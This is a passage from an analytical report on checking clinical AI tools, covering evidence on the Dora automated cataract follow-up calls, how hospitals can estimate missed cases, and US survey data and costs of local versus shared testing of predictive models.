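Dora's sensitivity was 60 of 64, or 94%, and its specificity was 113 of 131, or 86%. A clinician rang the four patients whom only Dora had cleared and found that none needed further review. Dora did worst on poor vision, recognising 8 of 12 cases, partly because a yes-or-no question left patients little room to describe what they saw. The two ophthalmologists who supervised all the calls were affiliated with Ufonia, but neither could see Dora's decisions.

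A weakness of this design is that the ophthalmologist heard the same call as the software, so neither could detect a problem if the patient felt nothing wrong. Later appointments give some idea of how much this matters. Within three months, doctors at the London trust had seen all 37 patients whom Dora had cleared, and at planned appointments they unexpectedly changed the care of 7 (19%). In Oxford, doctors saw only 39 of the 80 cleared patients again, and unexpectedly changed the care of 3 at planned appointments. Most of the changes were for a few inflammatory cells in the eye, which doctors often leave untreated when there are no symptoms. The figures suggest that the number of problems found depends on how many patients doctors examine, though they don't show that Oxford missed serious disease.

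Wanten and colleagues used a better reference standard, an eye examination within a day of the call. Dora called 98 patients four weeks after surgery. It missed no symptoms that a clinician heard in the recordings, but it missed four patients (4.1%) who the examination showed needed a change in their care. Three of them had no symptoms, including one with a piece of the old lens left in the eye, and the fourth had double vision caused by the other eye. A telephone call from a nurse would probably also have missed the three without symptoms.

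In the same study's results for the first week after surgery, only 1 of the 87 patients had a problem. Dora flagged 51 patients, including that one, which gave it a sensitivity of 100% against clinicians' telephone consultations. With only one case, the true sensitivity could be as low as about 21%.

Higham and colleagues found that, in routine use, 4 of the 767 patients cleared by Dora R2 needed an unexpected change in care within two weeks. They report a negative predictive value of 99.5%, the share of "no concerns" results that were correct. But the hospitals recorded only 21 reviews of these patients in those two weeks, 16 planned and 5 unplanned, so nearly all the others were counted as correctly cleared without being reviewed. The rate of 4 in 21 doesn't apply to them either, because the reviewed patients were probably not typical, since some came in with a new complaint.

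Higham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no reference standard for measuring sensitivity. They cite a sensitivity of 94% for Dora R2, but that figure comes from an earlier study in which Meinert and colleagues tested R1. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care* concludes that the 2024 results support further trials but do not establish that automated calls can replace conventional visits everywhere.

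The doctors checked LOLA's alerts against medical records or by contacting the patient. All 19 reports of bleeding proved correct, while alerts about kidney function and blood-clotting control matched less often. This check measures false alarms, but it can't reveal a bleed that a patient forgot to mention. About 63% of calls raised no alert.

None of these studies is large enough to show what happens with the most dangerous complications. *Safety and Acceptability of a Natural Language Artificial Intelligence Assistant* (de Pennington, Mole and colleagues, 2021) gives the rate of endophthalmitis, a severe infection inside the eye, as fewer than 1 in 1,000 operations. Meinert and colleagues saw no cases.

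### Ringing back patients the software cleared

A hospital can estimate how many patients its service wrongly reassures by having a clinician ring a random sample of those it cleared. Suppose the clinician reaches 300 of them and finds no missed problem. The true miss rate could still be about 1%, or 100 in every 10,000 patients cleared, because at that rate a sample of 300 would contain no missed patient about one time in 20 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). When the clinician finds no missed problem, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of patients reached.

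| Cleared patients reached, none with a missed problem | Highest plausible miss rate | Missed patients per 10,000 cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

Whether 1% is acceptable depends on which conditions the calls miss. Missing a hundred cases of mild inflammation might be tolerable, but missing a hundred infections would not be.

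Because the software clears most patients, even a small miss rate among them can also lower its sensitivity considerably. In the evaluation by Higham and colleagues, 75 of the 446 flagged patients needed attention. If 1% of the 767 cleared patients also needed attention, the sensitivity would be about 90%. If 4% did, roughly the share of patients missed in the Dutch study, it would be about 71%.

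The hospital should draw its own sample from all cleared calls, including any that the vendor's staff relabelled. Clinicians should agree beforehand what counts as a missed problem, such as one that would have led them to bring the patient in. A clinician should call the sampled patients back within a day or two, since a symptom that starts two weeks later was not missed in the original call. The clinician should not read the summary before calling, and should start with an open question.

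Some patients won't answer the callback either. If the clinician reaches only 240 of the 300, the upper limit on the miss rate rises to about 1.25%, and that assumes the missing 60 resemble the others. Callbacks also can't find problems that cause no symptoms, so the hospital should invite some cleared patients for an examination. Even if 100 examinations found nothing, the miss rate could still be as high as 3%.

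Meinert and colleagues allowed ten minutes for a nurse's telephone follow-up. At that pace, 300 callbacks take 50 hours, or about four hours a month over a year, though the hospital would have to start again if the software changed to a new version. For patients on blood thinners, the hospital can often do part of the check without a call by comparing their answers about clotting control with its own blood test results.

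### Unanswered and unfinished calls

Of the 1,580 eligible patients in the NHS evaluation, 222 never answered and 145 answered but didn't finish the call, so the software reached no proper conclusion about 23% of patients. Higham and colleagues say in one place that the hospitals assessed the notes of patients who didn't answer and discharged most of them, and in another that clinicians contacted them. A hospital needs to know which of these happens, because discharging patients who didn't answer also clears them.

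Completion differed by ethnic group.

| | Patients | Completed the call | Did not answer | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,337 | 78% | 13% | 9% |
| Asian | 64 | 63% | 25% | 13% |
| Black | 35 | 71% | 20% | 9% |
| Other or not stated | 144 | 76% | 14% | 10% |

Higham and colleagues conclude that there was no evidence of digital inequality, because a test across all four groups was not significant (P = 0.13). Comparing call completion among White and Asian patients alone gives a P value below 0.01. Choosing the widest gap after seeing the results exaggerates its significance, and 64 patients are too few to settle the question, but a 15-point gap is a reason to keep monitoring completion by group. The difference by age was smaller, with 74% of the youngest quarter completing the call and 69% of the oldest.

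These figures leave out people who had no chance to receive a call. Both NHS studies excluded patients with significant hearing or cognitive difficulties and those who couldn't hold the conversation in English. In the 2024 trial, these reasons accounted for 60 of the 542 eligible patients whom the researchers didn't recruit. LOLA's pilot had similar exclusions. Whether exclusion harms these patients depends on what they get instead, which could be a call from a nurse or nothing.

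Poor speech recognition usually causes unnecessary callbacks. Dora, for example, treats an unclear answer as a potential concern, and it failed to get a usable answer about vision from 12 of 199 patients, compared with 4 for the ophthalmologist. A wrong answer recorded with confidence is more dangerous. In the Dutch study, two patients reported floaters, but the software failed to capture their answers and asked again. Both then said they had none, and the software recorded that. The hospital should therefore count, for each age and language group, how often the software repeats a question and how often it clears patients. Meinert and colleagues doubt that their two sites covered the range of British accents.

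Calls in other languages would reach more people. Seven Turkish speakers in London told Sevgi and colleagues that they often relied on their adult children to translate, and that interpreters sometimes left out clinical details. They would accept an automated call in Turkish if they were told about it beforehand, could verify the caller, heard a slow, clear voice that could handle dialects, and could speak to a clinician about anything complex.

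An answered call may still convey very little. In *Development and Evaluation of a Surveillance System for Follow-Up After Colorectal Polypectomy*, patients answered 100 of 105 automated calls telling them when to return for a bowel check, but only 67 stayed on the line for more than 14 seconds, the time it took to explain the interval. *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted System in Postoperative Follow-up of Orthopedic Patients* (Bian, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) compared automated and human calls at a Beijing hospital. About 93% of connected calls succeeded in both groups. Medical matters made up 87% of the comments recorded by human callers and 10.7% of those from the automated calls, partly because human callers dealt with other comments during the call and didn't record them. The published figures imply that about 2.2% of patients called by humans and 1.1% of those called by the software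 made medical comments, but the second figure rests on only three patients.

### What to keep from each call

One of the four patients in the NHS evaluation who needed unexpected care had a fragment of lens left in the eye. During the call, the patient reported a white, painless eye and good vision, but asked about sensitivity to light. Dora flagged the call as a potential concern, but Ufonia's human reviewer changed the result to "no concerns". Higham and colleagues found this by going back to the call. If the hospital had seen only the final report, it would have blamed the software. Ufonia has since updated its reviewers' training and is adding automated checks.

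For each call, a hospital should hold:

- the audio recording and the transcript
- the meaning, confidence score and final classification for each answer, including answers the patient had to repeat
- the result of the fixed rule, and any change a person made to it afterwards
- the software version, the language, and the time of every attempt to reach the patient

The recording matters because the transcript comes from the same speech recognition that may have made the mistake. The recording is also sensitive health data, so the hospital needs a retention period that is long enough to cover complaints and acceptable to its data protection officer.

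With a year of transcripts, the hospital could search all its cleared calls for mistakes. *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* reports that a model trained for the task agreed with the reference answers 92.3% of the time, compared with 83.4% for four radiology trainees. A hospital could run a similar model over its transcripts and have staff listen to the calls where it disagrees with the vendor's result. This might find patients who mentioned pain and were cleared anyway, but not those who had pain and never mentioned it.

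### Easier and harder than with a scan reader

Several oversight duties are easier with automated follow-up calls than with software that reads scans. The hospital doesn't need the vendor's labelling rules, because its own clinicians can decide which symptoms should prompt a callback. A trained nurse can judge most calls, while only a radiologist can check a head scan. Staff can often trace an error to a particular answer. They also find false alarms within days, because a clinician rings every flagged patient.

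Missed cases are harder to measure, because nobody can go back a year later and examine a patient's eye as it was three weeks after surgery. Reports of harm are also less complete. The protocol for the 2024 trial was written on the assumption that patients with complications would come to the trial hospitals' own eye emergency services, but Higham and colleagues accept that some may have gone elsewhere.

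Whether the service does more good than harm also depends on what it replaced. In Buckinghamshire, a nurse or doctor used to ring every patient, so the hospital should compare Dora's misses with those of its staff. In Oxford, about two-thirds of patients used to go home with no planned hospital follow-up. For them, even an imperfect call adds a check, but hearing that all is well could make them slower to seek help when a symptom appears. The hospital could test this by comparing how soon patients with complications came to its emergency eye clinic before and after the calls began.

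## Staff, cost and shared testing

Calling back 300 patients takes about 50 hours of a nurse's time, and auditing a model in one department can take more than 100. A hospital can usually spare the time for either one, but a hospital with dozens of AI tools needs such checks for many of them and has to repeat them when a vendor changes a product. Surveys of American hospitals suggest that many don't do this much checking.

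### How many hospitals test their tools

The main evidence is a yearly technology survey by the American Hospital Association, a trade body. It goes to the chief executive of every US hospital, with a request that the person there who knows most about health technology answer it. Hospitals that use predictive models report whether they have evaluated all, most, some, few or none of them on data from "your hospital or health system", or that they don't know. They answer separately for accuracy, bias and, since 2024, monitoring after launch.

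Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues analysed the 2023 answers. McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, reports that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had tested for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias. Three later analyses used the same survey:

- ASTP, the technology policy office of the US health department, published a brief in September 2025.
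- Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, used the 2024 answers.
- Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, used both years.

| Analysis | Survey year | Models the hospital tested | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTP | 2023 | At least a few | 80% | 73% | Not asked |
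| ASTP | 2023 | All or most | 63% | 44% | Not asked |
| ASTP | 2024 | At least a few | 82% | 74% | 79% |
| ASTP | 2024 | All or most | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Huang and colleagues | 2024 | All or most | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Everson and colleagues | 2024 | All or most | 66% | 53% | 53% |

The largest differences come from what counts as testing. A hospital that has checked two of its ten models falls into the 82% but not the 71%. The choice of hospitals matters too. ASTP counts 1,587 hospitals whose models work through the health record, while Everson and colleagues count 1,752, including some whose models run outside it. In both analyses, roughly 1,130 to 1,150 hospitals had tested most of their models for accuracy, so the lower percentage seems to come almost entirely from the larger denominator. (The published percentages are weighted, so these counts are approximate.)

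Second-hand accounts add further errors. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026) describes 2,425 hospitals as using predictive models, but ASTP's figures show that 2,425 hospitals answered the question and 1,696 of them used the models. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) cites another study in which 47.4% of hospitals did not assess accuracy. That figure could be so high because the denominator includes hospitals with no models.

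Even the most careful of these percentages probably overstates how much testing hospitals do. A hospital that checked only its flagged cases could give the same answer as Mass General Brigham, which scored a model on 198,494 visits. The wording also lets a hospital say yes because another hospital in its group ran a test. In 2024, 15% of hospitals didn't know whether anyone had evaluated their models for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether anyone had evaluated them for bias. Only about half of all hospitals replied, and Huang and colleagues found that the others were smaller, more rural and less often part of a group. Weighting corrects for those differences, but not for hospitals that didn't reply because they had no testing to report.

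The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) calls it positive that most hospitals already evaluate their tools, but acknowledges that the depth of evaluation varies. This is a generous reading of the figures, in which Everson and colleagues found that a third of hospitals with predictive models did none of the three checks for most of their models.

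### Which hospitals test

ASTP's breakdown for 2024 shows that belonging to a group of hospitals matters far more than size.

| Hospitals | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Using the leading record vendor | 80% | 64% | 63% |
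| Using another record vendor | 52% | 45% | 49% |

The gap in accuracy testing between independent and system hospitals grew from 22 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2024. Part of the gap may come from the wording of the survey question, since only a system hospital can count a sister hospital's test. Among for-profit hospitals, 83% reported testing for accuracy, 83% testing for bias and 81% monitoring. These similar figures look like the result of a few head offices answering for many hospitals.

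Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that local testing was more common at hospitals with higher margins and at those that built their own models instead of using their record vendor's. Hospitals therefore seem less likely to test a model when they know less about how it works. But a hospital that can build a model already employs people who can test one, so the survey can't show that buying a model makes a hospital less likely to test it. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, Nong's team suggested reasons for not testing that include cost, too few technical staff, no financial incentive, and a belief that nobody requires it.

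In Huang and colleagues' analysis, the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. Such a hospital doesn't know which company to ask for the labelling rules or the update history.

Hospitals are using more AI tools. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. Hospitals that used any AI applied it to an average of 9.4 of 16 listed uses. About a third of all hospitals had a chatbot for patients, and 83% of those relied only on another company or their own staff for it, not on their record vendor.

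### What full testing would cost

Inova Health, a hospital group in Virginia, had about 70 AI features in use in September 2026 and was adding 12 or more a month, according to TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*. The Stanford audit by Lu and colleagues gives a rough idea of the time needed to test them. It took 344 hours across three departments, an average of 115 per department. The audit covered one model in primary care and two in each of the other departments, so the average was about 69 hours per model in each department. The second model added little work because the audit used the same clinicians' answers for both. Auditing a single new tool is closer to the primary care case, which took 145 hours, or 100 without the first-time work.

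A middle figure of 75 hours per feature gives the following, if a full-time employee works about 1,650 hours a year.

| Features audited once | Hours | Full-time staff for a year |
|---|---|---|
| The 70 already in use | 5,250 | About 3 |
| 144 added in the next year | 10,800 | 6 to 7 |
| Only the riskiest fifth of all 214 | About 3,200 | 2 |

At the Stanford audits' pace of 8 to 10 months each, a hospital that added 12 features a month and audited every one would have around 100 audits open at any time. These figures are illustrative, because Inova's growth may slow and many features won't need a fairness audit. But they leave out silent trials, monthly test sets and all other work after launch.

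A hospital needs more than money to test vendor AI. Lu and colleagues depended on an employee with special access to extract the Epic scores. Past daily scores weren't available, so they used scores from a single day in each department. Stanford also already held its patient data in a common research format. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* cites interviews showing that even among academic centres, some had well-defined evaluation processes while others relied on personal contacts, depending on their resources.

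Most hospitals save resources by evaluating most tools less thoroughly. Becker's Hospital Review's *How do hospitals define ‘safe to deploy’ for AI?* describes several methods. Parkview Health in Indiana sorts tools into high, medium and low risk and rigorously validates only those that influence diagnosis or treatment. Valley Health System in New Jersey sends vendors a detailed questionnaire, and an internal task force uses the answers to assess risk. WakeMed in North Carolina starts with a small pilot among enthusiastic clinicians. Risk tiers are a sensible way to ration staff time. A questionnaire collects only the vendor's statements, and a small pilot of a tool that detects head bleeds will show whether it is a nuisance long before it shows how many bleeds it misses.

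### Ways of sharing the work

A hospital group can employ one team to oversee AI at all its hospitals. Mount Sinai in New York has more than 100 AI uses in operation, about a third of them built in-house. Its assurance lab, an independent team within the group, tests the higher-risk tools for performance, bias and possible harm before launch, then monitors them. The group pays for the lab and keeps the data internal. The team has no more access to a vendor's model than a single hospital would, but it can compare results between the group's hospitals, and a large buyer has a better chance of getting a contract that requires the vendor to supply documents.

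Monitoring software can take over some of the routine work. Inova used to track its tools in spreadsheets and Word documents, and each vendor's performance report covered only that vendor's feature. It now uses a platform from the company Signal 1. Inova's teams at first chose the data connections and measures for each tool separately. They and Signal 1 then built standard sets of measures, which Inova's chief data and AI officer, Jon McManus, says cover about 95% of what a tool needs. That figure refers to choosing measures, not to staff hours, and Inova is not a neutral judge because it has helped to develop the platform. Mount Sinai is trying the same platform on four very different tools to see whether it matches the lab's existing checks with less work. The trial was only six weeks old when TechTarget reported on it.

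Monitoring software doesn't replace rereading scans that the AI tools didn't flag. To measure accuracy, the monitoring company needs the tools' outputs and the patients' diagnoses. The hospital also has to pay for the service and vet another vendor.

A registry, such as the American College of Radiology's Assess-AI, collects results from many hospitals that use the same product. The study of Aidoc's tool at 37 radiology practices shows that pooling outputs and reports on this scale is feasible. Participation usually requires fees or staff time, and the registry's operator sees whatever hospitals send. In return, a hospital can find out whether a change is local. If the tool's flag rate drops at 40 hospitals in the same week, the vendor has probably changed the model, while a drop at only one hospital is a reason to check its scanners. Pooling also shortens audits of small patient groups.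 The subgroup audit that would take one department nearly four years would take 20 similar departments about 70 days. But a registry that relies on radiologists' reports will not record the bleeds they missed.

The Coalition for Health AI has promoted a national network of outside assurance laboratories that would test products for many buyers. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a 2026 review, cites a proposal that both a health system's own team and outside reviewers should evaluate its tools. These recommendations don't show that hospitals with access to a laboratory choose better tools. A vendor may be more willing to show its training records to a laboratory under a confidentiality agreement than to every customer, but the laboratory has no right to demand them. If vendors pay for the testing, the laboratory has a reason to please them, and if hospitals pay, the independent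 hospitals that test least may not be able to afford it.

Conteh and colleagues point to MedPerf, an open benchmarking platform, as another approach. In this kind of federated testing, the software runs the AI model on each hospital's computers and sends back only the scores. Patients' scans stay at the hospital, but the vendor has to supply a copy of the model that can run there.

The law can give governments access that private bodies lack. Under the AI Act, a national authority can demand a vendor's technical documentation, including a description of its labelling procedures. Taxpayers or vendors' fees cover the cost. But neither the authority nor a notified body has to test the tool on any particular hospital's patients. A national health service could make disclosure a condition of purchase and also test the tool in its own hospitals. *Two Singapore public healthcare AI applications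 for national screening programs* describes a prediction model built from Singapore's national record system and used on the wards of every public hospital to find patients who need support after discharge. Because the public system held the data behind the model, it largely avoided the problem of vendor secrecy. This is evidence about shared building and use, not shared testing of commercial products, and most countries have no comparable national record.

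### Local or central testing

*Moving beyond the benchmarks* argues for local testing because patients, clinical needs and ideas of benefit differ between hospitals, so a model can look successful in one population and fail in another. The paper's example is Michigan's test of Epic's first sepsis model. Epic's second model is even stronger evidence for local testing, because hospitals needed very different thresholds to catch the same share of sepsis patients, and no central laboratory could have set one threshold for all of them.

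Supporters of central testing can also cite the Epic case. The fault was in the product's training labels, so every customer shared it, and one competent test before release could have warned hundreds of hospitals. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* itself reports that rural hospitals and those in deprived areas test least, so requiring every hospital to validate its own tools would place the heaviest burden on those with the fewest staff. Conteh and colleagues suggest that this lack of capacity also holds back monitoring, fairness and accountability. They propose a national AI registry, outside certification of products, and targeted help for poorer hospitals.

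Supporters of local testing reply that many failures begin inside the hospital. No certificate would have warned the Mayo Clinic that a renamed scan type would stop one of its algorithms from running. Supporters of central testing can answer that a small hospital's own accuracy test may include too few cases to give a precise result. A hospital that scans three heads a day, 5% of them with bleeds, sees about 55 bleeds a year, so it would need two and a half years to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points.

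How far a hospital should trust its own result depends on how much the tool's accuracy really varies from place to place. A standard statistical method for combining a local result with the average elsewhere gives:

weight on the hospital's own result = B ÷ (B + S)

B is the variance in true sensitivity between hospitals, and S is the variance that chance adds to a hospital's measurement. Suppose average sensitivity at other hospitals is 90% and true sensitivity varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 4 points, so B is 16. If a small hospital measures 80% on 55 bleeds, S is also about 16, so its result and the average deserve equal weight and the best estimate is about 85%. A hospital that measured 80% on 400 bleeds should put nearly 90% of the weight on its own result, for an estimate of about 81%.

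If the standard deviation between hospitals were 10 points, even the small hospital should mostly trust its own test. If it were 1 point, the hospital could almost ignore its test and spend the time finding scans that never reached the tool. Estimating that variation for a commercial product requires results from many hospitals running the same version, and often only a vendor with customers across the country could already have them.
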